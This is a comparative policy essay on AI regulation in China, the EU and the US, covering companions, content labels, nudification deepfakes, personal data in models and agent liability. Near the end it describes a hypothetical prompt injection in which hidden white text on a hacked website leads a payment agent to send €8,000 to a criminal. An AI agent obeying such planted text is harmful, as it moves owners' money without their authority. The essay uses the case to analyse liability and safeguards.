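| Question | China's companion measures | EU AI Act, Article 5 | California's SB 243 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System | Yes, if the app offers sustained emotional interaction | Yes | Yes, if the app can sustain a relationship |
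| Harm | Yes, though damage to real relationships may also be necessary | Rarely, because manipulation or a listed vulnerability, and significant harm, are necessary | No |
| Party | Yes, the provider | Yes, the provider or deployer | Yes, the operator |
| Place | Yes for providers in China, doubtful for those abroad | Yes, wherever the provider is | Yes, for users in California |
| Date | Yes, since July 2026 | Yes, since February 2025 | Yes, since January 2026 |
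| Enforcement | Yes, fines up to 200,000 yuan and orders to close the service | Yes, fines up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover | Yes, lawsuits by injured users |

All three instruments are in force and bind the company that runs the app, so they differ mainly in the harm they cover. The AI Act's maximum fine is over a thousand times China's, but it applies to a ban that would rarely cover emotional dependence.

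The Chinese measures prohibit providing a virtual boyfriend to a 15-year-old, and the EU's ban on exploiting vulnerability due to age could realistically apply. SB 243 adds only break reminders and limits on sexual content, if the operator knows the user's age. The KIDS Act would give the EU a clearer rule for a user this young.

### The help that bans remove

Critics of strict rules reply that companions also help people. Sixth Tone interviewed a 24-year-old student in Kunming, surnamed Li, who talked to a companion for more than five hours a day and said it had pulled her out of a spiral of self-doubt. Such accounts have experimental support. De Freitas and colleagues, in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, found that talking to a companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching online videos.

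Legislators in US states have introduced nearly 100 bills on chatbot safety. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, Ambrose (2026) argues that many of these bills copy measures that did not work for social media, such as age verification and blanket bans. She prefers parental controls and safeguards against documented harms, so that children keep access to useful tools.

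The evidence of benefit is real but covers short periods. De Freitas and colleagues followed users for a week, and dependence takes much longer to develop, so a companion could relieve someone's loneliness at first and worsen it months later. The benefit and the risk come largely from the same features, since memory and constant availability make a companion both comforting and hard to give up. This is a good reason to regulate how companions behave over time, for instance when users try to leave, rather than leave them unregulated.

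The objection is strongest against a ban for adults. Chinese regulators did not impose one, and their measures encourage companions for elderly people, but many adults lost their companions anyway because platforms found it easier to withdraw. Chen Yu, a doctoral student at Fudan University who studies AI companionship, told Sixth Tone that better rules would be preferable to bans, and that platforms closing a service should help users save memories and move their characters elsewhere. The Chinese measures require a provider only to tell users before it closes a service, or to publish a notice if it can't. Alibaba announced the end of Qwen's companions eleven days in advance.

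## Labels that mark AI content without stopping its harm

Telling users of an AI companion that it is software does little if they already know. Similarly, labels that identify pictures, recordings and text as AI-made help when the harm is deception, but do very little when the content itself is harmful.

### Three kinds of mark

Anyone can crop a visible label off an image, even one that meets China's mandatory standard. The standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025), requires the lettering to be at least 5 percent as high as the image's shorter side, which is 50 pixels on a picture 1,000 pixels wide and 1,500 high.

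Metadata is information stored in the same file as the picture, such as the name of the generator and the date. Content Credentials, the best-known format, adds a cryptographic signature that shows whether anyone has changed the metadata. But a screenshot creates a new file without the metadata, and some platforms discard it when they compress an upload.

An invisible watermark changes an image's pixels in a pattern too faint to see but that a detector can look for. Suppose the pattern encodes 48 bits, and the detector reports a match when at least 40 are right. The watermark can then be detected even if compression corrupts eight bits. But an unmarked image has a 50% chance of matching each bit, so about 1.7 in a million pass the test by chance. A platform that checked 100 million unmarked images a day would wrongly flag about 165 of them.

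Watermarks last longer than metadata, but a determined person can remove them. In 2023, Zhao and colleagues erased the invisible watermarks they tested by adding noise to marked images and reconstructing them with another AI model. The images looked almost the same afterward.

### A fake photograph of a fire

Suppose a man uses an image generator to make a realistic photograph of his local hospital on fire, downloads it and posts it on a social network.

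The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) assigns labelling duties to almost everyone involved. The generator must put a visible label on the image and record its name or code and a content number in the metadata. A watermark is optional. A user who posts the image must declare that it is synthetic. The platform must check the metadata and label the image for viewers as AI-generated if the metadata shows it, possibly AI-generated if only the user has declared it, and suspected AI-generated if the platform finds only traces of generation. App stores must check generators' labelling materials before listing their apps.

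The man can legally get an image without the visible label. Article 9 of the measures lets a provider supply one if the user agrees to take over the duty to label it and the provider keeps a log for at least six months. The image should still contain hidden metadata, but a screenshot would not include it. If he posted the screenshot without declaring it as AI-generated, and the platform found no trace of generation, viewers would see no label. He would have broken the rules, and so would anyone who sold him a tool for stripping labels, but an authority would have to discover the violation before it could act.

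In the EU, Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires the provider of a generator to mark its output in a machine-readable format, and Article 50(4) requires the deployer to disclose a deepfake. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes people acting privately and non-professionally, so the disclosure duty would bind a news site that ran the hospital picture but not the man who made it at home. The Act also does not require platforms to keep or display the provider's mark. The DSA only lists deepfake labels among the measures that the largest platforms may take to reduce systemic risks.

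Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that the European Union adopted in July gave generators already on the market four more months to start marking their output. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) notes that this grace period ended on 2 December and that a breach can now cost a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

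California's AI Transparency Act requires the large generators it covers to embed a hidden mark, offer users a visible one and provide a free detection tool. The legislature extended the act to platforms in 2025, but their duties begin only in January 2027.

| Step | China | European Union | California |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generator | Visible label and metadata | Machine-readable mark | Hidden mark, optional visible label, detection tool |
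| Person who posts | Must declare and label | Must disclose a deepfake, unless acting privately | No duty |
| Platform | Must check metadata and show a label | No duty under the AI Act | From January 2027, must detect and show provenance data and not knowingly strip it |
| App store or model host | App stores must check labelling materials | No labelling duty | From January 2027, hosts may not knowingly offer generators that omit the marks |

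### How often the label reaches the viewer

Many image generators did not mark their images properly before the law required it. Rijsbosch and colleagues examined 50 widely used ones in 2025 and found adequate machine-readable marking in 38 percent and adequate deepfake labels in 18 percent.

More labels were lost on platforms. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded a video made with OpenAI's Sora, which carried Content Credentials, to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that it was not real, and only in the description. In a larger audit that autumn, Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, put 516 AI-made or AI-altered posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, which labelled only about 30 percent of them. Some of the unlabelled posts came from Google's and Meta's own generators.

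These were mostly voluntary promises by American companies, so the results show how far the technology falls short when companies have little reason to make it work, but not how platforms will behave under a legal duty. Partial labelling can also mislead people. Pennycook and colleagues found in 2020 that attaching warnings to some false headlines made people more likely to believe false headlines without warnings. Viewers who get used to AI labels may make the same mistake about unlabelled pictures.

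Public evidence on Chinese platforms comes mainly from the regulator. Less than three months after the labelling measures took effect, the CAC acted against a batch of mobile apps that did not comply. MLex's *China moves against mobile apps over lapses in AI-content labeling rules* (2025) reports that the CAC summoned the operators, set deadlines for corrections, and had apps removed from stores or shut down. In February 2026 the CAC closed several investigations into platforms that had spread unlabelled AI content, which Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration published batch of typical cases regarding investigations into online platforms* classifies under user-generated content and e-commerce.

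Large companies also failed to label AI content properly. *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps* (Jiang, 2026) reports that on 28 April the CAC announced it had summoned the operators of ByteDance's video editor CapCut, image generator Dreamina and companion app Catbox, known in China as Maoxiang. According to Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026), the measures included inquiries, correction orders and warnings, and the authorities also penalized the individuals responsible. These are mild penalties for a company of ByteDance's size. Still, China had been carrying out inspections for a year before the EU or California could punish anyone for a missing mark.

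### When everyone knows the picture is fake

Suppose instead that a man uploads a colleague's holiday photo to a "nudification" site. The site returns a realistic picture of her naked, with "AI-generated" across the corner and complete metadata, and he sends it round the office. Every recipient knows that it is fake, but it still humiliates her. In terms of the six coverage questions, a labelling law can cover this system and its provider without addressing the harm.

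Until December 2026 the EU left such cases to other laws, each covering part of the problem. Euronews reported in May that EU law had addressed deepfakes only indirectly, through privacy and transparency rules. Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament who helped lead the negotiations on the amendment, spoke of a perceived "lacuna", or gap.

Data protection law was the most likely to cover the tool. An intimate fake of an identifiable person uses her personal data, and the site has no lawful basis for that. In October 2025 Italy's data protection authority temporarily barred the nudification service Clothoff from processing Italian users' data, according to MLex's *Clothoff fake nudity AI tool banned from using Italian users' personal data* (2025). The order covers only one service in one country, and such orders are hard to enforce against operators who hide their names or work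 from outside the EU.

Platform law mostly acts after publication. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched for the names of all 720 MEPs on 200 websites known for sexual deepfakes, celebrity leaks and similar material. They found 50 MEPs depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography, including 46 women, or about one in six female MEPs. Many of these cases were search records whose content had disappeared or may never have existed, so the total is uncertain. Manipulated images were still online for eight MEPs, all women. The study also found pages for 22 MEPs that showed their biography or portrait beside a link to a nudification app, which bears more directly on the tools used to make such images.

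The DSA's yearly risk assessment covers gender-based violence, but the 200 sites are too small to have to do one and are often outside the EU. They only have to respond to notices, so the victim must first find the image. Searches for ten MEPs still returned results from the site CFAKE almost four months after the authorities seized its domain.

In some member states, including France and Italy, making or sharing such an image is a crime. A 2024 directive gives every member state until June 2027 to criminalize publishing such fakes when they are likely to cause serious harm. But police often can't identify the culprit, and prosecuting one user leaves the site available to others.

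China's rules apply to the tool more directly. Its 2023 generative AI measures prohibit public services from generating obscene content, and its deep synthesis rules require services that edit faces to prompt users to get the consent of the person shown. A nudification service for the Chinese public was therefore unlawful before the labelling measures existed. A copy of the software on someone's own computer, like other systems not offered to the public, falls mostly under civil and criminal law.

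### Grok

In late December 2025, users of the social network X found that they could ask Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress people in photographs. When a user replied to a woman's post with such a request, Grok's account published the edited picture beneath it. JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026) attributes the loophole to an update of Grok's image-editing tools.

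The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok produced on X over 11 days. It estimated that about 3 million of the 4.6 million were sexualized images of people, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group counted images of people in swimwear and underwear as sexualized, so the total is much larger than the number of nude pictures.

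The pictures were, in effect, clearly labelled as AI-generated, because an account called Grok posted them in reply to a public request to Grok.

X first limited image generation on the network to paying subscribers. On 14 January 2026, it announced measures to stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. AlgorithmWatch's *Sexualized images on X* criticizes the company for blaming users for their prompts.

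Regulators relied on existing laws. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, announced a formal investigation under the Online Safety Act on 12 January. California's Attorney General opened an investigation two days later and sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter on 16 January. On 26 January the European Commission opened DSA proceedings on whether X had assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its service. Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened a GDPR inquiry in February.

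The Commission could bring its case because X is one of the largest platforms. The law professor Guido Noto La Diega explained in the University of Strathclyde's *EU regulation of AI deepfakes* that the DSA allowed regulators to order X to change the feature or switch it off. A small site offering the same function had no equivalent duty.

### The EU ban and what it leaves out

The EU's July amendment added a ban to Article 5 of the AI Act that applies to systems of any size. Since 2 December 2026, nobody may place on the market, put into service or use an AI system that makes realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without consent. The consent must be explicit and cover the generation itself, so agreeing to pose for a photograph does not count. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material.

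The ban applies to providers in two situations. The first is when the system is intended to make such material, as with a nudification site. The second is when the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can get without significant technical changes, and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent it and correct reported misuse. An image editor like Grok's would fall under the second.

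The safeguards can include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering its output. They have to match the state of the art but don't have to be perfect. A company that fixes its filter after a single failure has probably not broken the ban.

The recitals exclude realistic pictures of partly undressed people from the ban if they show no intimate parts or explicit activity. The ban therefore does not cover a tool that puts a colleague in a bikini without asking her, although X's own restrictions in January covered such images, which probably made up a good part of the Grok total. The ban also excludes cartoonish depictions and edits to an existing intimate image that do not make it more explicit, such as changing the background.

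The ban on use covers only deployers who set out to make the prohibited material. A person acting privately is not a deployer, so the man who made the picture of his colleague may be outside the AI Act entirely. The draft guidelines on the ban, open for comment until 8 January 2027, could clarify this. For now, his conduct falls mainly under national criminal law.

In Tech Policy Press' *EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear*, a critic named Semenzin argues that the person who creates or shares an image should have to prove consent, so that the victim never has to prove its absence. The final recitals go some way towards this by calling for systems intended for intimate images of real people to include a way to collect consent and demonstrate it later. But recitals are not binding, and a user could presumably forge a consent form.

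The Next Web reports on an audit by the group AI Forensics of Spaces, small apps that users run on the Hugging Face platform. Only 3 percent of the audited Spaces moderated their output. The article argues that bans aimed at consumer apps miss models that anyone can download, since removing one app leaves the model beneath it online. That is partly right. Article 5 prohibits systems rather than models, so a bare model file is harder to cover. But a Space that undresses people on request is itself an AI system, and whoever offers it in the EU can be its provider, however obscure it is.

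### Nine sites out of ten

*EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reports that nine of the ten leading nudification sites were still online in the EU on the afternoon its ban on them took effect, according to research commissioned by Green MEPs. The sites drew over 38 million visits worldwide in October, more than six million of them from the EU. The only one that seemed to be gone was governed by Estonian law.

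A check on the first day suggests which sites will respond to a European regulator and which may not, though it is not a fair test of enforcement. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum fine for prohibited practices is also smaller than it looks, because it is the lower of €35 million and 7 percent of worldwide turnover. For a site with an annual turnover of €2 million, the maximum is €140,000.

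The Commission has therefore turned to the companies that lead users to the tools. On 2 December it sent requests for information under the DSA to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta (European Commission, *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*). It says app stores are often the main way users reach the tools. A year earlier, Offlimits (2025), a Dutch organization, had found no apps in either store specifically aimed at making nudes, while a Google search immediately led to sites that reviewed and promoted nudification websites. Both can be true if the apps in the stores are presented as ordinary photo or face-swap editors.

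This second route has advantages because Apple and Google have offices, lawyers and assets in the EU and can't quickly move to another domain. Shultz and colleagues want to extend it by imposing due-diligence duties on payment companies, web hosts and domain registrars, which the DSA requests don't cover.

### Removal within 48 hours

The US Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of a person without consent, including AI-made ones. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. Since 19 May 2026, platforms that mainly host users' content must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The FTC enforces the removal rules.

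The table sets the Act beside EU law at each stage of the harm to an adult victim.

| Stage | EU before 2 December 2026 | EU since then | US federal law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Offering the tool | Data protection orders, country by country | AI Act ban | No specific ban |
| Making the image | Criminal law in some countries | The same, plus a ban on use that may miss private individuals | No general ban |
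| Publishing it | Criminal law in some countries, data protection law | The same, with a criminal offense in every country due by June 2027 | Crime under the Take It Down Act |
| Removing it | After a notice, with no fixed deadline | The same | Within 48 hours of a valid request |

The American deadline gives victims a protection that the EU still lacks, as Shultz and colleagues point out. It is also much easier to test than "reasonable and adequate" safeguards, because a regulator only has to compare two timestamps. But the victim has to find the image and ask for its removal. An image that colleagues share by private message may never reach a platform with a duty to remove it, and a nudification site that gives the image only to its user has not published it.

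Civil liberties groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, object that 48 hours is too short for a small platform to check a request and that the Act does not penalize false requests. Platforms may then delete lawful pictures to be safe. The objection is serious, particularly for satire and news. A ban on the tool raises fewer such problems because no one has to judge individual posts quickly.

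Some American officials have targeted nudification apps without a federal ban. In July 2026, San Francisco told Apple and Google to remove the apps from their stores, according to the OECD's *San Francisco Orders Apple and Google to Remove AI 'Nudify' Apps* (2026). In November, three senators questioned technology companies about such apps in stores and advertisements, according to Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden, Markey, Lujan Question Tech Companies Over Proliferation of ‘Nudify’ Apps* (2026).

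### What labels are for

Defenders of labels can reply that these complaints are unfair because nobody designed labels to judge content. According to a CAC announcement reposted on zgm.cn, labels are meant to alert the public and help officials supervise and trace content. Legislators can require labels and also pass laws against harmful content, just as they can require seatbelts and ban drunk driving.

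Tracing is useful even for sexual deepfakes. If an image's metadata names the generator and gives a content number, investigators can identify the company, whose records may lead them to an account. Tracing also supports the EU ban, because providers must correct misuse that people report to them, and victims can report it only if they know which system made the image. Operators of nudification sites will rarely mark their output, so tracing mostly helps with mainstream tools such as Grok.

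The trust argument depends more on how many marks survive. At a 30 percent labelling rate, a missing label is almost no help in judging whether a picture is real. Marking genuine photographs may work better, since a forger would remove an AI label but a news agency or an insurance claimant has good reason to keep a mark of authenticity. California has also passed a law requiring camera and phone makers to include an option to record a photograph's origin in devices first produced for sale in the state from January 2028.

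## Personal data inside models and company records

Under the GDPR, people can ask a company what personal data it holds about them, have mistakes corrected and, in many cases, have the data erased. These rights depend on the company being able to find a person's record, as it can in a customer database where each person has an entry.

Training a language model adjusts billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, until the model predicts text well. Each document changes many weights very slightly and is not stored as a separate entry. Nobody can point to the weights that hold a particular person's address, but the model may still produce the address when someone asks for it. Germany's federal data protection authority, BfDI (2025), warned that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data word for word.

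### Do weights contain personal data?

*Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper from Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI), concluded that large language models do not store personal data. A model does not store the name "Mia Müller". It works with fragments such as "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and its weights reflect how likely one fragment is to follow another in a given context. The link between "Mü" and "ller" reflects a pattern in German rather than information about a particular person. The authority concluded that people have rights over what goes into a chatbot and what comes out, but not over the model itself, and that a company may lawfully use a model that somebody else trained unlawfully.

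One objection is that researchers have extracted training data from models. In 2023 Nasr and colleagues recovered thousands of passages from ChatGPT with about $200 worth of queries. HmbBfDI replied that only means of identification that are legal and don't take disproportionate effort count under the law. The $200 doesn't include the researchers' time and expertise, or the nine terabytes of text they needed to check their results. Such an attack might also be a crime in Germany.

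National data protection authorities in the EU must decide case by case, from the developer's documentation, whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings these authorities together, set out the test in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (December 2024). A model is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that someone could extract the personal data directly and very unlikely that a query would reveal it, intentionally or not. Some models can never pass, such as one fine-tuned to imitate a particular person's voice.

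If a model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to running it, even if the developer trained it unlawfully. Otherwise, a company that adopts someone else's model has to check how the developer trained it.

The EDPB's test is better because it covers accidental disclosure of personal data. Someone who asks a chatbot about a neighbor and gets a true answer has made no special effort. But the duty to check another company's training may be unrealistic. HmbBfDI's *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2025* (2026), the Hamburg authority's annual report, describes compliance as almost impossible to prove for large language models, because their training data comes mostly from the open web.

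The same report accepts that the EDPB's opinion replaces Hamburg's 2024 position. The commissioner had apparently abandoned that position some months earlier, at a hearing in Cologne in May 2025, according to two attendees cited in Pesch's *AI hot mess*. In that case, a consumer group was trying to stop Meta from training on public Facebook and Instagram posts. The court let Meta go ahead.

The closest later rulings come from copyright law. On 31 July 2026, in a case against the music generator Suno, a Munich court held that a model contains a copy of a song if technical means can make the song perceptible from the model's parameters, according to Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*. Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026) notes that the judgment is not final. An English court had earlier held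 that an image model was not an infringing copy, but nobody in that case had shown that the model memorized any of the pictures, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025).

The Munich court's reasoning resembles the EDPB's test, but it would be harder to use for personal data. The court inferred memorization from the length and complexity of the matches between songs and outputs. A birth date or a one-word diagnosis is too short to support that inference, since the model might have guessed it.

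Since January 2025, California's Consumer Privacy Act has recognized that personal information can exist in AI systems "capable of outputting personal information". The European Commission proposed a narrower definition, under which information would not be personal data for a company that could identify the person only with disproportionate effort, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission proposes revisions to GDPR and other digital rules*. That would have made Hamburg's old position easier to defend. The member states' draft dropped the change, which France and Poland welcomed in the Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026). The GDPR amendments are moving more slowly than the AI Act amendment adopted in July, according to ZTFR's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* (2026).

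### A request for erasure, step by step

Suppose a woman wrote about her epilepsy on a patients' forum under her full name. An AI company copied the forum into its training data. Its chatbot now mentions her epilepsy to anyone who asks about her, and she wants this to stop.

A person who wants her forum post deleted first asks the forum, which can find the post by searching for her name and normally has a month to respond. If the forum refuses, the data protection authority can order it to delete the post and can then check the page.

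Deleting an online post doesn't delete an AI company's copy, so the person it names has to make a second request, if she can find out which companies have a copy. The company can search its training set for her name and remove the text. This keeps the text out of future models but doesn't change the one already in use. *Personenbezug in großen Sprachmodellen* (Bortnikov and Gosten, 2026) puts the training data of one Llama 3 model at 15 trillion tokens (the fragments into which a model divides text). A 300-token post would be one part in 50 billion, and no company will retrain a model to remove it. This is why the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) suggests leaving some time between collecting a dataset and using it, so that people can object before training begins.

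The only alternative to retraining a model is "unlearning", a group of still-experimental techniques for removing information from a finished model's weights. One respondent to the German consultation compared the problem to deleting every official picture of Mickey Mouse. The model would still have the concept from all the copies and references.

Graux and colleagues found that neither the GDPR nor the AI Act provides a workable way to carry out the right to erasure once personal data is spread through a model's weights. Companies are still bound to honor requests that they can't technically fulfil. The study describes this as a problem of implementation, not a missing law. The GDPR can therefore pass the first five of the six coverage questions and fail on enforcement.

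An authority could order the company to delete the whole model, which is one of the possible remedies the EDPB lists for unlawful training. In the United States, the FTC made the photo app Everalbum delete face recognition models in 2021 because it had built them from users' pictures without proper consent. This remedy is plausible when a company has misused many people's data, but not in response to one woman's request.

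Realistically, she can get a filter that stops the chatbot from giving out the information. Hamburg's city administration does this with its own chatbot, LLMoin, which uses a list of blocked entries to handle objections, corrections and erasure requests. HmbBfDI approved the system, partly because only city staff use it.

A company that uses a filter to block a name must keep that name on a list. The filter may also block answers about other people with the same name, while missing a misspelling or a question that describes the woman without naming her. If the developer has released the model's weights for download, people who run their own copies don't have to install the filter.

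| Where the data is | What the company can do | Can an authority check it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forum post | Delete it | Yes, by looking at the page |
| Training set | Delete it before the next training run | Yes, with access to the dataset |
| Weights | Retrain, or attempt unlearning | Not reliably |
| Chatbot's answers | Filter them | Partly, by trying different prompts |

In the consultation, 76 percent of the responses on this question favored chatbot-level measures such as filters, and only 4 percent thought unlearning was usable. These figures come from just 30 submissions, more than half of them from business, which has an interest in the cheaper solution. Bortnikov and Gosten describe filtering as treating the symptoms, but also as the only practical option at present. The Commission's proposed GDPR amendments would accept filtering for some sensitive data when removing the data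 would take disproportionate effort.

The AI Act requires logs for high-risk systems so that authorities can trace what went wrong, but the logged prompts may contain personal data. Graux and colleagues note that a company can't selectively erase stored prompts without damaging the record it has to keep.

Fines have done little to resolve the problem of personal data inside models. Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024, but the Court of Rome annulled the decision in March 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe*.

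### Consent before training

Companies can't easily remove data from a trained model, so the best time to protect it is before training. China's Personal Information Protection Law requires separate consent for the use of sensitive personal information, such as details of someone's health or finances, so agreeing to an app's general terms is not enough. The companion measures apply this requirement to training on users' sensitive chats.

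Withdrawing consent after a model has been trained does not make the earlier use of the data unlawful. If deletion is technically difficult, Article 47 of China's Personal Information Protection Law requires the company to stop all processing of the data except storing and securing it. Applied literally to model weights, this rule would require the company to switch off the model, which a regulator is unlikely to demand for one user.

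The EU normally requires explicit consent for sensitive data too, with exceptions. Freshfields (2025) reports that in the Meta case, the Cologne court accepted training on sensitive details that users had posted publicly themselves. That reasoning would not cover a private conversation with a chatbot.

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so no federal rule requires a company to get an adult's consent before training on their chats. Whether it can do so depends on its own terms, and the FTC can act if the company breaks them. About twenty states have general privacy laws, most of which require consent for the use of sensitive data. California's law instead lets people limit that use afterwards.

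### The limits of HIPAA

The privacy rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) applies only to health insurers, most doctors and hospitals, the clearinghouses that process their claims, and contractors who handle patient data for them. It doesn't cover health information held by anyone else, though many Americans assume that federal law protects whatever they say about their health.

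If a man tells a nurse that he has HIV, HIPAA generally requires the hospital to get his written permission before using that fact for anything other than treatment, payment or running the hospital. HIPAA does not apply if he tells a consumer chatbot the same thing, even if the chatbot gives medical advice, because the chatbot company is not his doctor. It would apply if the hospital supplied the same software to patients under a contract with the developer. HIPAA's protection also usually ends when a patient has the hospital send his records to an app he chooses.

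This boundary exists because hospitals and insurers held most health records in 1996, and a law covering health information held by anyone would also bind running clubs and online forums. But the boundary works poorly for chatbots, because people tell them things they would otherwise tell a doctor.

Some states have filled part of the gap. Washington's My Health My Data Act requires consent before a company collects or shares health data beyond what its service needs, and people can sue over violations. The FTC requires some health apps to notify users of a breach, which includes the company sharing data without permission.

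### The sale of Character.AI's chats

When the companion service Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, its users' conversations became an asset that could be sold. The company had stored every exchange on its servers, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). It had stopped minors from having open-ended chats in 2025, but their earlier conversations were still stored.

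Two days after Character.AI filed for bankruptcy, a group of state attorneys general told the court that any sale would have to address child safety, privacy and chatbots that posed as doctors. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) notes that this was only a notice that the states might object, which they did in late November. *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella, 2026) counts the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia. *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the material for sale included the chats of 2.1 million minors, and that the only publicly named bidder was formed a day before the company chose it.

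In early December the company announced that a buyer had won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. The service will keep running and user data will go to the buyer, except for the accounts and data of people under 18.

The main US rule on selling customer data in bankruptcy is in the Bankruptcy Code, not a privacy statute. Congress added it in 2005, after the failed retailer Toysmart tried to sell its customer list despite promising not to. If a company's privacy policy forbids giving personal information to outsiders, the company can sell that information in bankruptcy only in a way that fits the policy or with the court's approval. Before approving a sale, the court must hear from an independent privacy ombudsman and find that no one has shown the sale would break other laws. State consumer protection law can therefore affect the outcome, because breaking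 a promise to customers may be a deceptive practice.

Many privacy policies reserve the right to transfer data if the business changes hands, and companies with such a clause may never trigger the rule. The rule may also not cover some chat logs, because the Code's definition of personal information centers on names, addresses, and phone and card numbers. A log linked to an email address probably counts, but one without it may not, even though someone who has confided in an AI companion for months has often revealed who they are.

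The terms of the sale excluded minors' data, most likely because the attorneys general objected. Federal children's privacy law would not have required this for teenagers, since it covers only children under 13. Adults got much less protection, although the promise the attorneys general cite was made to users in general. The GDPR would still apply to the chats of users in the EU, and the buyer would need its own legal basis for using them.

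Leaving the minors' records out of the sale does not delete them or change the model weights. If Character.AI trained any of the models it is selling on those conversations, the buyer will get whatever the models retained.

### Using platform law against DeepSeek

The American states could at least object before a judge who controlled the sale. German data protection authorities had no comparable power over DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose chatbot became popular worldwide in January 2025. The company stored users' chats and uploaded files on servers in China, without showing that the data had protection equivalent to the EU's. The GDPR applied, but DeepSeek had no office in the EU, so an order or a fine would have been hard to enforce.

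In May 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek to withdraw its apps from German stores, stop transferring user data to China or make the transfers lawful. DeepSeek did none of these. On 27 June, after consulting other German authorities, she reported the apps to Apple and Google as illegal content under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act. That article lets anyone report illegal content to a hosting service, which must then decide on the report promptly and carefully.

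Combining the DSA with the GDPR is legitimate because legislators linked the two laws. The DSA defines illegal content as anything that breaches EU or national law, which includes the GDPR. As with nudification apps, this combination puts pressure on Apple and Google, which European regulators can reach.

The notice is still weaker than an order, because Apple and Google have to consider it but may disagree with it. Removing the apps would leave DeepSeek's website available and would not bring back or erase the data already in China.

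## Responsibility split between developers, deployers and users

Apple and Google could decide whether DeepSeek's apps stayed in their stores, but they had no control over the chats on DeepSeek's servers. Most AI products involve several companies with this kind of partial control. One trains the model, another adapts it and a third deploys it. A law can require each company to do its own part properly without making any of them responsible for the result.

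### One payment, three companies

The problem is most obvious with AI agents, which plan and carry out actions using tools such as a web browser or a bank account. Suppose a laboratory publishes an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. A software firm fine-tunes it to handle invoices, connects it to a browser and a payment system, and sells the resulting agent. A property manager uses the agent to pay tradespeople from a repair fund that belongs to the owners of 40 flats. The agent may pay up to €10,000 without approval.

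The agent visits a roofer's website to check an invoice. A criminal has hacked the site and added a sentence in white text on a white background, which says that the roofer has changed banks and gives a new account number. The agent reads the sentence along with the rest of the page and sends €8,000 to the criminal.

Security researchers call this prompt injection. It works because a language model receives its user's instructions and the contents of a web page as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. The lawyer Sarah Zhao notes in *China's new AI rules* that researchers have already used such attacks to make open-source agents take unauthorized actions.

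| Party | What it knew | What it could have done | What it could not do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Laboratory | Models sometimes obey text that they read | Train the model to resist, and publish test results | See how others use the model, or call back copies |
| Software firm | Its agent would read web pages and pay bills | Make the agent ask a person before paying a new account | See the spending limit each customer sets |
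| Property manager | Whose money it was, and how much the agent could spend | Set a lower limit, or phone the roofer about the new account | Inspect or retrain the model |
| Flat owners | Perhaps not even that an agent paid the bills | Almost nothing | Change any of the settings |

All three companies may have done what anyone asked of them. The laboratory published a warning about hidden instructions. The software firm repeated it in the manual and included an optional setting that sends new bank details to a person for approval. The manager followed every compulsory step in the manual, and the setting was only a recommendation. The danger came from the combination of a model that obeys hidden text, a tool that moves money and a high limit, and nobody had the job of checking the combination. (The criminal owes the money back in any legal system, but the police will probably never find him.)

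### China's three levels of decision

China has the most specific official text on AI agents. On 8 May 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the industry ministry MIIT and the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, issued "implementation opinions" on them. The CAC's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) lists unauthorized actions and loss of control among the risks that prompted the opinions.

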